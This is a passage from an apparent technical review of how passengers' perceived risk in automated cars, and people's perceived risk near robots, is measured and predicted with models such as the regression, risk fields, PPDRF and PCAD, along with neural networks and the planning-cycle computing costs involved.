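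However, the experiment measured trust, which only roughly indicates perceived risk. In the 2022 experiment, the correlation between trust and perceived risk was −0.92 when ratings were averaged for each of the 20 events, but only −0.65 across individual ratings. Brain regions also serve more than one purpose, so a passenger doing difficult arithmetic might show some of the same activity as one monitoring the car. The method is useful for studying how people react to automation, but few passengers would wear its light-emitting headset on everyday trips.

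### From one rating per clip to a continuous curve

The 2025 study by He and colleagues collected far more ratings by recruiting licensed drivers online instead of using a laboratory. They simulated 105 motorway events and cut the videos into six-second clips. The events were of four types: a vehicle merged and braked, the vehicle ahead braked without a merge, a vehicle moved in from the next lane, or the automated car itself merged into traffic. Each person watched 16 events and rated every clip from 0 to 10.

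Because each rating covered only the most dangerous moment of a clip, the researchers inferred the rest in four steps:

1. Read from the simulation script when the other vehicle appears, changes lane and brakes.
2. Attach a curve to each of these moments that rises fairly quickly and falls more slowly, as the handset ratings did in the simulator.
3. Combine the curves with a baseline, which is the person's perceived risk when nothing much is happening.
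4. Adjust the heights of the curves, the baseline and the speed of recovery until the highest point in each clip roughly matches the rating for that clip.

In symbols, perceived risk at time t is

r(t) = b(t) + F[w₁k₁(t − τ₁), w₂k₂(t − τ₂), …]

where b is the baseline, τ the time of a manoeuvre, k the shape of the curve attached to it and w its height. F combines the curves. For merges it takes roughly the highest one at each moment, because adding overlapping curves could create a peak that nobody reported.

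The basic shape comes from the gamma distribution:

k(t) ∝ t^(α − 1) × e^(−t/β)

The curve starts at zero when the manoeuvre begins, peaks (α − 1)β seconds later and then declines. He and colleagues set α and β from the handset ratings, and for some manoeuvres they used separate values for the rise and the fall.

Suppose a vehicle brakes 14 seconds into an event. A viewer rates the clip from 12 to 18 seconds as 8 and the next clip as 4. The fitted curve must peak at about 8 before 18 seconds. If it is falling when the next clip starts, its highest point in that clip is at the beginning, so it must be about 4 at 18 seconds. The two ratings determine how high the curve goes and how far it has fallen by 18 seconds, but whether it peaks at 15 or 16 seconds depends on α and β.

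The inferred curves also give an average for each clip. In one clip the automated car followed another closely, and both the peak and the average over the six seconds were 5.41. In another the vehicle ahead braked, and the peak was 5.11 but the average was only 2.78.

The researchers also discarded about 22% of the ratings. The 2,164 people in the final sample each rated 84 clips, which gave 181,776 ratings, and 141,628 remained after screening. For each event, the researchers dropped a person's sequence of ratings if its correlation with the average sequence was below 0.3. This is a sensible way to remove ratings from people who clicked at random, but it could also remove those of someone who was frightened by the merge itself and relieved once the car began to brake. The remaining data therefore probably make people look more alike than they are.

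The viewers watched on their own screens, couldn't intervene and felt no braking, so He and colleagues put more weight on comparisons between moments and events than on absolute levels. A designer should do the same, because someone who rates an event 6 on video might rate it differently in a moving car.

### How well does the method recover a known curve?

He and colleagues could test the method on data from the simulator experiment because its participants had given continuous ratings. They set aside nine of the 18 merging events for the test and used the other nine to set the curve shapes. They cut each 18-second handset recording from the test events into three six-second pieces and kept only the highest value in each, as if a viewer had rated three clips. They also kept the recording's first and last values. From these five numbers they inferred a curve and compared it with the full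 recording.

The average error was 0.29 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two curves put the moments in the same order from least to most dangerous. The correlation was statistically significant in eight of the nine events. It was weak in the ninth, where the error was only 0.27 but perceived risk hardly changed. An error that would matter little in a frightening merge can hide most of the variation in perceived risk during a mild one.

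The test covered only one of the four types of event, because the simulator experiment included no lane changes from the side and no merges by the automated car itself. The inferred curves for those types rest on the assumption that perceived risk rises and falls much as it did in the events tested.

### Can the handset ratings be trusted on timing?

The handset recordings have a more serious problem. In 2022, He and colleagues wrote that continuous perceived risk accurately reflected the spoken ratings. But in their 2023 preprint on PCAD (potential collision avoidance difficulty), a new formula for perceived risk, they reported that participants had pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern whatever the risk at that moment. They thought the timing depended more on the instructions than on the danger on the road, and declined to test the formula's moment-by-moment predictions against that timing.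 The 2025 study then took its curve shapes from simulator handset ratings.

These are all the same data. The preprint cites the 2022 experiment as the source of its merging events, and the 2025 study cites it as the source of its handset ratings. The descriptions also match, including the 25 participants with a mean age of 40.6.

The statements from 2022 and 2023 can both be true, because the 2022 claim rests on how high the ratings went and the 2023 doubt concerns when they rose and fell. A participant might wait for the brake lights, press up to the number she has in mind, hold it for a few seconds and let go. Her peak would be right every time, but the rest of the recording would show only how she uses the sensor. His 2024 thesis includes both the favourable claim and the doubt about timing, in different chapters.

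The training may have encouraged this habit, though He doesn't identify it as the cause. Participants practised by pressing to a number from 0 to 10 and holding it for at least three seconds. That is half the length of a clip in the online study, so a habit learned in practice could strongly affect the inferred curves.

The main text of the 2025 study doesn't mention the doubt, and the test on nine events can't resolve it. That test compares handset recordings with curves whose shapes were fitted to other recordings by the same people. If everyone always pressed in the same pattern out of habit, the shapes fitted to one set of events would match the other set very well, which would improve the test result.

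Pupil size provides independent evidence because it doesn't depend on people pressing a sensor. He and colleagues compared the average pupil trace in each of the nine test events with the inferred curve, shifting one by up to three seconds in either direction to find the best match. The median correlation was 0.79, and in four events the match was better than chance would explain. However, at the best match, the pupil trace was anywhere from 3 seconds ahead of the inferred curve to 2.5 seconds behind it, depending on the event. This supports a rise and fall in arousal around the time of the braking, but it can't establish when perceived risk peaked.

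The doubt matters less than it might, because the manoeuvre times come from the script and the heights of the curves come from the online ratings. He and colleagues also warn against using the curves to study exactly when risk peaks within a clip. It seems reasonable to use them to judge how high perceived risk rose and roughly how long it stayed high. The speed of the rise and the delay between the brake lights and the peak are still assumptions.

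Researchers could test those assumptions without a handset by stopping the same video at a different moment for each viewer and asking how dangerous the situation is at that point. With enough viewers, the answers would form a curve of perceived danger over time that doesn't depend on how anyone presses a sensor.

### Measuring perceived risk near robots

Robot researchers often use questionnaires. A popular one, Godspeed, comes from *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety of Robots* (Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues, 2009). Godspeed measures perceived safety by asking people to rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised.

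These scales record how a person feels, whereas participants in the driving experiments rated how dangerous an event was. Someone may be surprised but see no danger when a robot hands her a present, or feel relaxed beside a robot arm that she knows could break her wrist. Because feelings and judgments of danger can differ, no fixed rule can convert a Godspeed score into a danger rating from 0 to 10. People also usually fill in the questionnaire after the encounter, so it can't show which movement alarmed them.

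The distance people keep from a robot is a behavioural measure of perceived risk, like braking in a car. *Influences on Proxemic Behaviors in Human-Robot Interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) studied how close 30 people would get to a mobile robot. People who had owned pets or had experience with robots accepted shorter distances, and those with negative attitudes to robots kept further away when it approached. A robot can measure distance easily, but interpreting it would require information about the person. The surroundings matter too, because a worried person in a narrow corridor may have no room to step back.

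In *Physiological and Subjective Responses to Articulated Robot Motion*, Kulić and Croft (2007) recorded heart rate, sweating and the activity of a muscle used in frowning while people watched a robot arm move. They also collected people's ratings of their own anxiety and surprise. When the arm moved fast, people reported less of both if the software had planned its path to reduce the danger to them. This result is useful to designers because it links the ratings to how the software plans the arm's path.

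*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2022) describes a more recent experiment in which 27 young adults interacted with a social robot whose behaviour was meant to cause discomfort, a loss of control or distrust. The researchers recorded participants' bodily signals and filmed their faces, and participants filled in questionnaires after each condition. The bodily signals predicted the ratings of perceived safety better than facial expressions did.

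This is more encouraging than the weak results for pupils and heart rate in the driving simulator, but the task was easier. Each questionnaire covered a whole condition, so the signals had to match a general state rather than a danger that lasted seconds. None of these three robot experiments used a full-size walking humanoid, which can fall on someone and so may worry people in a way that a wheeled robot or a fixed arm does not.

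## Predicting perceived risk from what the machine can sense

When a vehicle merges 10 m ahead, an automated car can measure the gap, both speeds and both accelerations within a fraction of a second, but it has no time to ask the person in the driver's seat how dangerous the merge looks. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that predict the person's rating from these measurements. Four models date from 2020 to 2024, and neural networks trained on larger sets of ratings followed in 2025.

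### A regression on the gap and the braking (2022)

The simplest model came out of the simulator experiment with 25 participants. A regression finds the weights that bring a formula as close as possible to the recorded ratings. In the form that He and colleagues give in their 2023 preprint, it is

R = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(g) − 0.201 × a − 0.038 × L + 0.470 × F

where R is the rating from 0 to 10, g the smallest gap during the event in metres, a the strongest braking of the vehicle ahead, L the number of years the person has held a licence, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Because of the logarithm, halving the gap always adds 1.7 points, whether it shrinks from 20 m to 10 m or from 10 m to 5 m.

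Harder braking raises the rating, even though the braking term has a minus sign before it. The 2024 paper by He and colleagues gives braking as a negative acceleration, between −8 and −2 m/s², so subtracting it increases the rating.

For the motorway example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The gap shrinks from 10 m to 9.8 m before the automated car starts to brake. With the average braking of 7 m/s², it falls to 9.2 m by the time the two speeds match.
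2. The gap term is −2.473 × ln(9.2) = −5.49.
3. The braking term is −0.201 × (−5) = +1.01.
4. Together with the constant, this gives 4.90.
5. A man who has held a licence for ten years gets 4.90 − 0.38 = 4.5. A woman with a new licence gets 4.90 + 0.47 = 5.4.

| Situation | Collision probability if the vehicle ahead brakes | Man, ten years' licence | Woman, new licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m gap, average grip | 1.4% | 4.5 | 5.4 |
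| 10 m gap, good grip | about 1 in 10 billion | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 20 m gap, average grip | 0.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Good grip sharply reduces the collision probability but lowers the predicted rating by only 0.05 points. The formula has no term for grip, so the rating falls only because the car stops closing in slightly sooner. The person in the driver's seat can't see grip either. Doubling the gap improves safety much less but lowers the rating by 1.8 points.

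With a gap of 10 m and no braking, the regression predicts ratings of 3.3 for the man and 4.2 for the woman, so most of the final rating would come from the merge itself. This is an extrapolation, because the vehicle ahead braked in every event used to fit the regression.

The formula has odd implications outside those events. It leaves out the car's own speed, so a 10 m gap gets the same rating on a motorway as in a car park. For the experienced man in the example, the predicted rating exceeds 10 once the gap is below about a metre. The formula also assigns no perceived risk to a merging vehicle until it has entered the lane, although a passenger may well be watching it drift over the line before then.

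To predict risk from moment to moment, He et al. replace the smallest gap and hardest braking with the current gap and braking, and leave out the personal terms. Because this version doesn't use earlier values, with the original weights its prediction drops by a full point the instant the vehicle ahead releases its brakes, although a frightened passenger is unlikely to recover that fast.

### The driving risk field (2020)

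A car can also frighten its passengers by passing too close to something at the side of the road. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, describe risk as a field spread over the road ahead of the car. It is highest near the bumper and fades with distance and towards the sides. At a point x metres ahead and y metres to the side, its height is

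p(x, y) = s × (x − v × t)² × e^(−y² / 2σ²), with σ = m × x + c

where v is the car's speed and t the "preview time", or how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The field falls to zero at the distance v × t. The width σ grows with distance at the rate m from a starting width c, and s sets the overall height. The model multiplies the field by a severity value wherever there is an obstacle and adds up the results.

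The data came from a simulator in which people drove at 25 m/s until one of 77 obstacles suddenly appeared ahead. They steered round it and rated the risk with a number that had no upper limit. With the values that He and colleagues later fitted to this experiment, a small obstacle 50 m ahead and 2 m to the side counts for about a fifth as much as one straight ahead, whereas the regression would not count the one to the side at all.

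He and colleagues call those numbers perceived risk, but their appendix says participants rated the steering effort they needed. Perceived risk and steering effort probably rise together in an emergency, but an obstacle that takes little steering to avoid could still be terrifying to pass.

The field does not depend on the other vehicle's speed, so a lorry 30 m ahead moving at the same speed as the car behind it produces the same value as a wall 30 m ahead, if the two have the same size and severity.

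### A collision-risk model adapted to perception (2023)

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues published a model in 2020 that estimates actual collision risk as an amount of energy. In their 2023 preprint, He and colleagues adapted it on the assumption that drivers make a similar estimate but with their own idea of how unpredictable other vehicles are. They call the result the Perceived Probabilistic Driving Risk Field, or PPDRF. For a moving vehicle, the perceived risk is

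R = ½ × M × β² × Δv² × p

where M is the mass of the automated car, β the other vehicle's share of the two vehicles' total mass, Δv their predicted relative speed and p the collision probability as the driver sees it. The model looks 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead and uses the time with the highest probability. It assumes that the automated car keeps its present acceleration, and that the other vehicle's acceleration follows a bell curve centred on its present value.

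When the brake lights come on in the motorway example, the automated car has not reacted yet, so in the model it continues at 25 m/s. The vehicle ahead is braking at 5 m/s², which would close the 10 m gap in 2 seconds. If the standard deviation of its braking is 2 m/s², close to the value that He and colleagues fitted, and both cars are 5 m long, the probability that they overlap at that time is about 49%. Their relative speed would then be 10 m/s. If both cars weigh 1,500 kg, the perceived risk is ½ × 1,500 × 0.25 × 100 × 0.49, or about 9,200 joules, which a further step has to convert to a rating.

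The objective estimate for the same moment was 1.4%, because it accounts for the car's braking. PPDRF therefore models a passenger who doesn't know whether the car has detected the hazard. This seems accurate for a first-time passenger, but not for one who has watched the car brake smoothly many times.

Stationary obstacles get a different formula, in which the probability shrinks exponentially with distance but never drops below 0.001.

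### PCAD: how hard the collision is to avoid (2023–2024)

The fourth model appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. It builds on Fuller's idea that people feel at risk when driving becomes difficult. PCAD, short for potential collision avoidance difficulty, expresses that difficulty as the smallest change in velocity that would take the car off a collision course. He and colleagues write it as

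R = |v_safe − v′| × β × (v / v_ref)^α

where v′ is the car's velocity as the person perceives it, v_safe the nearest velocity that avoids the collision, v the actual speed and v_ref a reference speed such as the speed limit. β is again the other vehicle's share of the total mass, so a lorry counts for more than a car. The exponent α sets how much speed matters.

The model determines which velocities are safe using a rule that pilots use. If another aircraft stays at the same angle in the window while it gets closer, the two will collide. Cars have width, so PCAD checks how the lines between the front corners of the automated car and the rear corners of the other vehicle turn. If some turn clockwise and others anticlockwise while the distance shrinks, the car is heading for a point between the corners. If they all turn the same way, it will pass to one side.

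In the motorway example, after 0.3 seconds the automated car is 9.8 m from the car ahead and closing at 1.5 m/s. Slowing down by 1.5 m/s would take it off the collision course. So would drifting sideways at just under 0.3 m/s, if both cars are 1.8 m wide, and PCAD counts whichever change is smaller. It therefore rates the situation as easy to escape even if there is a crash barrier on one side and a lorry on the other. He et al. acknowledge that the model treats braking and steering alike, though drivers don't, and that they have tested it with only one other road user at a time.

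So far the model would give zero at the merge itself, when both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s. PCAD avoids this by adjusting the two velocities to allow for what a person might expect to happen next:

v′ = v + a × t_a + u

The term a × t_a is the change in velocity if the present acceleration continues for a short time t_a. The term u is an average over sudden moves the vehicle might make, and it always points towards the other vehicle. A vehicle 10 m ahead therefore creates some difficulty even at equal speeds, because it might brake.

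Some of these terms have little support in the data. When He and colleagues fitted the model to the merging events, t_a for the vehicle ahead was 0.01 seconds, so braking at 5 m/s² changes its perceived speed by only 0.05 m/s. The effect of the car's own speed is also uncertain, because that speed barely varied between events. Any α from 0 to 2.5 gave a reasonable fit. Halving the speed would leave the predicted risk unchanged if α is 0 and cut it by 82% if α is 2.5.

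### How the four models compare

He and colleagues fitted all four models separately to 414 ratings of merging events from the 2022 simulator experiment and to 2,496 ratings from the obstacle experiment. They rescaled each participant's ratings from the obstacle experiment to a scale of 0 to 10. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the model's prediction and one person's rating. The adjusted R² is the share of variation in the ratings that the model accounts for, corrected for the number of fitted values.

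| Model | Error, merging | Adjusted R², merging | Error, obstacles | Adjusted R², obstacles | Obstacles "detected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.18 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 0.38 | 9% |
| Driving risk field | 2.58 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.90 | 100% |
| PPDRF | 2.76 | 0.90 | 3.34 | 0.50 | 100% |
| PCAD | 2.25 | 0.90 | 2.27 | 0.90 | 100% |

PCAD is the only model that does well on both datasets. The regression and the risk field each slightly outperform PCAD on the data they were made for, but do worse than PCAD on the other dataset.

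The R² of 0.90 looks much better than the error of about 2.3 points, though both describe the same predictions, because He and colleagues calculated R² on the average rating for each type of event and the error on individual ratings, which vary much more. For the man in the motorway example, the prediction was 4.5 with an error of about 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly a third of people like him would rate the merge below 2.3 or above 6.7. A car that relied on the prediction would often mistake a relaxed passenger for a worried one.

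These figures also measure how well each model fits the ratings used to calibrate it. PCAD has seven adjustable parameters for the merging data, which cover only 18 types of event.

The detection rates prove very little. A model "detects" the risk in an event if its output is not zero, and He and colleagues count every event as risky, so a model that always returned 0.1 would score 100%. PPDRF could not have scored less than 100% on the obstacles, because its formula for stationary objects always gives a value above zero. The only informative figure is the regression's 9%, which confirms that it does not respond to anything outside the car's own lane. To test detection properly, researchers would also need to include events that people considered safe and count the false alarms.

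### What happens in a new setting

A carmaker will want to use a model on roads where nobody has collected ratings. He et al. tried this by fitting each model to one dataset and testing it on the other.

| Model | Error, merging (fitted to obstacles) | Adjusted R² | Error, obstacles (fitted to merging) | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 7.72 | 0.88 | 3.20 | 0.38 |
| Driving risk field | 5.14 | 0.00 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
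| PPDRF | 4.86 | 0.20 | 3.48 | 0.11 |
| PCAD | 2.37 | 0.79 | 2.28 | 0.90 |

PCAD loses very little, but the risk field does badly, perhaps because its fitted preview time differs so much between the merging events and the obstacles. The preview time is 1.2 seconds for the merging events, which puts the edge of the field 30 m ahead at 25 m/s, and 8.1 seconds for the obstacles, which puts it about 200 m ahead. A vehicle 10 m ahead produces four times as much risk as one 20 m ahead with the shorter preview time, but only 11% more with the longer one.

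The seven-second difference in preview time between the simulators is more likely to come from the field ignoring relative speed than from people looking further ahead in one of them. At 25 m/s, a driver is 4 seconds from a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead, but a vehicle 100 m ahead moving at the same speed is no immediate threat. The formula treats the two the same, so the fitted preview time has to compensate. That value depends on the experiment as much as on the driver, and a designer shouldn't reuse it in a new setting.

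The regression's predictions for the merging events are off by almost 8 points, but they still rise and fall with the average ratings (R² = 0.88). Only their level and scale are wrong, so a few local ratings might be enough to correct them. This kind of adjustment could not fix the transferred risk field.

PCAD's success here rests on two simulator experiments, both with the hazard in front of the car. He and colleagues later gave it a harder test in their online video study, comparing its output over time with the perceived-risk curves they had inferred for 105 motorway events. PCAD's average error was 1.62 points, against 2.12 for the risk field. But in 13 of the 27 events where the automated car itself merged into traffic, PCAD's output correlated negatively with the inferred curve, so it tended to fall as perceived risk rose.

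Which of the two models does better also depends on the measure. In all 27 events like the motorway example, where a vehicle merges and brakes, the risk field followed the rise and fall of perceived risk more closely than PCAD, even though its error was larger. A designer who wants to know when a passenger is becoming more worried during a merge might reasonably prefer the risk field, but PCAD is better for estimating how worried the passenger is.

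The fitted values varied in this study too. He and colleagues fitted each model four times, leaving out a different quarter of the events each time. The risk field's preview time was between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds in three of the fits and 0.16 seconds in the other. PCAD's t_a for the vehicle ahead ranged from 0.12 to 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.01 in the 2024 paper. For braking at 5 m/s², a t_a in that range adds between 0.6 and 4.9 m/s to the perceived closing speed. PCAD can evidently predict similar ratings with quite different values, so those values are weak evidence about how people judge danger.

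### Neural networks (2025)

The four models each start from a theory, or at least a simple form, and then fit a handful of values. A neural network starts with very little theory and adjusts many weights until its output matches the examples. He and colleagues trained a network with about a million weights. Its inputs are 18 quantities, such as speeds, accelerations and distances, each given as its present value and its average over the last 5 seconds. The averages give the network information about the recent past, which the regression lacks.

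The network's average error was 0.51 points on events not used in training, less than a third of PCAD's. Within events, the average correlation between its output and the inferred curves was 0.81.

This error isn't comparable to the 2.3 points from the earlier tests. Most of the earlier error came from differences between individual viewers, while the network predicts a single curve for the whole group. The network was also trained on the inferred curves, so some of its accuracy comes from reproducing their assumed shape. If perceived risk actually peaks a second earlier than those curves show, the network will have learned to predict the peak a second late.

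The unseen events were also fairly similar to the training events. The merging events combine three gaps, three speeds and three strengths of braking. If the training data lacked a merge at 15 m and 100 km/h with moderate braking, they probably included the same merge with slightly harder braking. A tougher test left one whole type of event out of the training data. For merging with hard braking, the median error was then 0.43 points, and it fell to 0.26 when the researchers added ten events of that type. A carmaker could easily collect ten examples, provided that it knew which new situations needed them.

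It is hard to tell from the network's million weights which inputs it relied on, so He and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much they contributed. They sorted the inputs into signs of conflict (such as closing speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash) and signs of stability (such as distance and speed). At medium levels of perceived risk, signs of conflict made up 43% of the total contribution when risk was steady and 58% when it was rising. As risk fell, the share from distance and speed increased again.

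If passengers respond the same way, a car could frighten them less by braking smoothly and help them recover sooner by widening the gap. But the shares describe how the network predicts perceived risk, and it may rely on patterns that people don't use.

In the ratings themselves, the gap seems to matter far more than the braking. In the merging events, the effect size (η², roughly a share of the variation) was 0.169 for the gap and 0.002 for how hard the other vehicle braked. The gap also has more influence in the regression, but by a much smaller margin. The viewers watched a video and felt no deceleration, so the braking figure is probably too low for a real car.

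In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) trained a different kind of network on footage of real traffic. Their 42 volunteers watched three screens and rated risk continuously from 0 to 4 for about 24 minutes. The footage included traffic lights, turns and pedestrians, which the motorway studies lack.

The network's input includes a separate calculated collision risk for the front, rear, left and right of the car. The network processes the car's motion and its surroundings as separate sequences, then learns which parts of one matter for the other. Yang and colleagues report a 10.0% improvement over earlier methods.

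Before training, they tested which inputs were related to the ratings. Risk in front was the most strongly related, followed by the car's own acceleration. Risk from behind and the car's speed were more weakly related, and those relationships could be due to chance. They conclude that reducing a car's acceleration may calm people more than reducing its speed.

### From the average passenger to this one

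The model's error for individuals is over 2 points, so the obvious next step is to add information about the person. The regression includes sex and years of driving, but these terms are small. The man and the woman in the motorway example differ by 0.9 points, less than half the typical error. Other factors must explain most of why some passengers are more nervous than others.

Yang and colleagues group drivers by sex, age, experience and driving style (conservative, moderate or aggressive), and train a separate version of the network for each group. This is a sensible compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person, since few people would watch enough videos to train their own. But their volunteers all had similarly short experience, with licences held for one to six years and two on average, so a carmaker can't learn much from these groups about a driver of 60.

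He and colleagues suggest that PCAD's values could also be fitted to one person, so that someone who expects other drivers to do stupid things gets a larger term for sudden moves by others. But they developed and tested PCAD for drivers in general. A wide range of values fit the same group equally well, so a few ratings probably couldn't determine the right values for one passenger.

A simpler correction would be to learn how far a passenger's ratings usually are from the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts 5, 5 and 4 for three merges, and she rates them 7, 8 and 6. The car could add 2.3 points to its future predictions for her. This works only if she is consistently more nervous than average. If she was tired that day, or had just read about a crash, the correction will be wrong by next week. With only three ratings, the car should start with a smaller correction and increase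 it as more ratings come in.

It isn't clear how much of the 2.3-point error such methods could remove. Part of it comes from lasting differences between people, and part from the same person rating an identical merge 4 one day and 6 the next. No model could predict this second part from the vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. Participants in the 2022 experiment saw each merging event twice, so its data could be used to separate the two parts, at least for ratings made a few minutes apart.

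### Photographs and language models as stand-ins for people

All of these models depend on human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect for every kind of street. Some researchers have tried to predict perceived risk from camera images instead. For *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023) asked 1,378 people to rate the risk in still pictures taken from a car on German roads. Two features that software can extract from a picture, the number of people in it and the average size of the other road users, predicted the average ratings with a correlation of 0.62. Adding the car's speed raised the correlation to 0.75.

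Speed had the opposite effect from the one in PCAD. Pictures taken at higher speeds got lower risk ratings, presumably because people drive fast on open roads and slowly in crowded streets. Both results can be right, because driving faster on a given road makes it feel more dangerous, but the roads where cars go fast tend to look safer. A model trained on pictures could therefore wrongly predict that speeding up calms passengers, which would be dangerous if a car's planner relied on it.

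A language model that accepts images can rate the pictures directly. In *Putting ChatGPT Vision (GPT-4V) to the Test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) gave 210 of these pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4V. Its answers varied, so they repeated the question, worded it in several ways and averaged the results. Combined with the features from the image software, these scores correlated at 0.83 with the average human rating.

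That is good enough to be useful. A carmaker could have a model rate a million recorded scenes and show people only the ones it rates as worrying. But this is again a correlation with averages, and a still picture doesn't show closing speed or braking, so the motorway example would look almost the same whether the vehicle ahead was braking or pulling away.

Researchers can also tell a language model to answer as a particular person, for instance a 70-year-old woman who has never been in an automated car. Such personas could in principle stand in for a varied group of respondents. A fair test would compare the spread of the answers as well as the average, and check whether the same kinds of people are more worried among the personas as in the real group. If half of a group rates a situation 2 and the other half 8, personas that all answer 5 match the average but not the rating of any person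 in the group. Even personas that pass this test may reflect what people write about old age and nervousness more closely than what old or nervous people feel in a car. They seem more useful for finding questions to put to real passengers than for deciding that a manoeuvre won't frighten anyone.

### Robots near people

The vehicle models can't be applied directly to robots. A warehouse has no lanes, so there is no "vehicle ahead" to measure for the regression. A robot arm can swing sideways or reach over someone's head, and its elbow may come closer to a person than its hand.

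*Real-time safety for human–robot interaction* (Kulić and Croft, 2006) calculates a danger index by multiplying factors for the distance between the robot and the person, the speed at which they approach each other, and the effective inertia of the robot's arm at the point nearest the person. The index is highest when a heavy arm moves quickly towards someone close by. Like the collision model behind PPDRF, it was designed for physical danger and would need similar adaptation to predict people's ratings of perceived risk.

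The adaptation could work, since people in Kulić and Croft's later experiment felt less anxious when the software planned a fast arm's path to reduce the danger to them. But inertia may need a different treatment. A passenger knows roughly what a lorry weighs, while a visitor to a factory can't tell whether an arm is hollow plastic or solid steel, and will probably judge by its size. If the arm is much heavier or lighter than it looks, the index would estimate the danger correctly but mispredict how afraid the visitor feels.

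PCAD's central idea seems easier to transfer because it doesn't depend on roads. A robot could calculate how much a person would have to change her own movement to stay out of its way. Unlike distance alone, this measure could show that a robot 1 m away is harder to avoid in a corridor than in an open hall. The calculation would have to include the walls, which PCAD currently leaves out.

A robot would also need a term for differences between individuals. In Takayama and Pantofaru's experiment, people who had owned pets let a mobile robot come closer, but a delivery robot can't sense whether a pedestrian has owned a pet. A car can learn the habits of the few passengers it carries for years, whereas a robot in a public place meets most people once, for a few seconds. It therefore has to rely on the average response and leave a margin for people who are more easily frightened.

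## Keeping both estimates current in real time

A formula for perceived risk gives a number that soon goes out of date. At 25 m/s a car moves 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, so its software has to recalculate both objective and perceived risk many times during a merge.

### One planning cycle

Automated machines usually work in planning cycles. A cycle is a fixed interval, often about 0.1 seconds, in which the machine updates its picture of the world and chooses its next movement. When the vehicle ahead brakes in the motorway example, one cycle goes like this:

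1. **Sense.** Radar and cameras measure the gap and the other vehicle's speed. In its first tenth of a second of braking, that vehicle loses 0.5 m/s and the gap shrinks by only 2.5 cm.
2. **Predict.** The software works out what the vehicle may do over the next few seconds, such as brake to a standstill or release its brakes.
3. **Estimate objective risk.** For each path that the automated car could take, the software calculates how likely a collision is and how severe it would be.
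4. **Estimate perceived risk.** For the same paths, it predicts how dangerous the situation would seem to each person affected.
5. **Choose.** It compares the paths and picks one.
6. **Act.** It sends commands to the brakes and steering, then starts again with new measurements.

The car's response time of 0.3 seconds is three such cycles. If the software misses one deadline and the car brakes after 0.4 seconds, it has 62.5 m to stop instead of 65 m. It must then decelerate at 5.0 m/s² instead of 4.8 m/s², and the collision probability rises from 1.4% to 2.3%.

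The people affected include those outside the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate the risk of a collision between the car and another road user twice, once using the car's uncertainty about that person and once using that person's uncertainty about the car. A pedestrian doesn't know whether the car is about to brake, so the risk calculated from her side may be much higher. Both calculations estimate collision risk rather than fear, but a model of her perceived risk also needs to use her viewpoint.

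Ertle built a similar loop for service robots in 2013. The robot's software generated the situations its possible actions could lead to, a separate component assessed the risk of each situation, and the planner used the results to choose an action. He tested the system in simulation and on a robot.

Before the next cycle begins, the software must choose a path whose collision risk it has checked and prepare a fallback path, such as braking in its own lane. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that there may not be enough time to plan a new safe path after a fault, which is a good reason to prepare one in every cycle. The perceived-risk estimate can be a cycle or two old, since a small delay usually only reduces comfort somewhat.

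### A computing budget

In their 2023 preprint, He and colleagues timed the four models of perceived risk. PCAD, the model based on how hard a collision is to avoid, took an average of 2.79 milliseconds per step in the merging events. If a car had 50 road users around it and 100 candidate paths to compare, running one calculation for each of the 5,000 combinations would take about 14 seconds, or 140 times as long as the 100-millisecond cycle.

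| Model | Average time per step | Time for 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.00018 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Driving risk field | 1.30 ms | 6.5 s |
| PCAD | 2.79 ms | 14 s |
| PPDRF | 6.14 ms | 31 s |

He and colleagues describe PCAD as the slowest model for merging events, but by their own measurements PPDRF took more than twice as long.

The multiplication is only illustrative. The 2.79 milliseconds is the average time to calculate one risk value for one neighbouring vehicle, measured over 124,614 steps on a laptop processor. It doesn't include detecting the vehicle or predicting its path, and a car has to meet its deadline every time, not just on average. In the obstacle experiment, PCAD took 6.70 milliseconds because it had to search a wider range of velocities. The 5,000 calculations cover only the passenger's view of the other road users, and adding their views of the car would double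 the number. But a carmaker could use faster code and a faster processor. The true figure could be much higher or lower than 14 seconds, but a car clearly can't run PCAD in this form on every combination.

The easiest way to save computing time is to leave out road users who can't matter in the next few seconds. With 3 road users and 10 paths, PCAD needs 84 milliseconds, which just fits into the cycle. But the filter may remove someone who does matter. A cut-off at 80 m would drop an oncoming car 100 m away on a country road, even though two cars each driving at 25 m/s would meet in 2 seconds. Filtering by time of arrival avoids that mistake. Even then, the passenger may be nervously watching a motorcyclist whom the filter has removed as harmless, so perceived risk probably needs its own filter, based on what the passenger can see.

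Engineers can also calculate the answers in advance and store them in a table. For a vehicle straight ahead, the five inputs to PCAD are the gap and each vehicle's speed and acceleration. Twenty values for each input make 3.2 million combinations, which take two and a half hours to compute on the same laptop. Sideways position and movement add five more inputs, and filling that table would take about 900 years. Tables therefore work only for simplified situations. The software also has to estimate values between entries, and these estimates are least accurate where the risk changes abruptly, such as where two vehicles stop being on a collision course.

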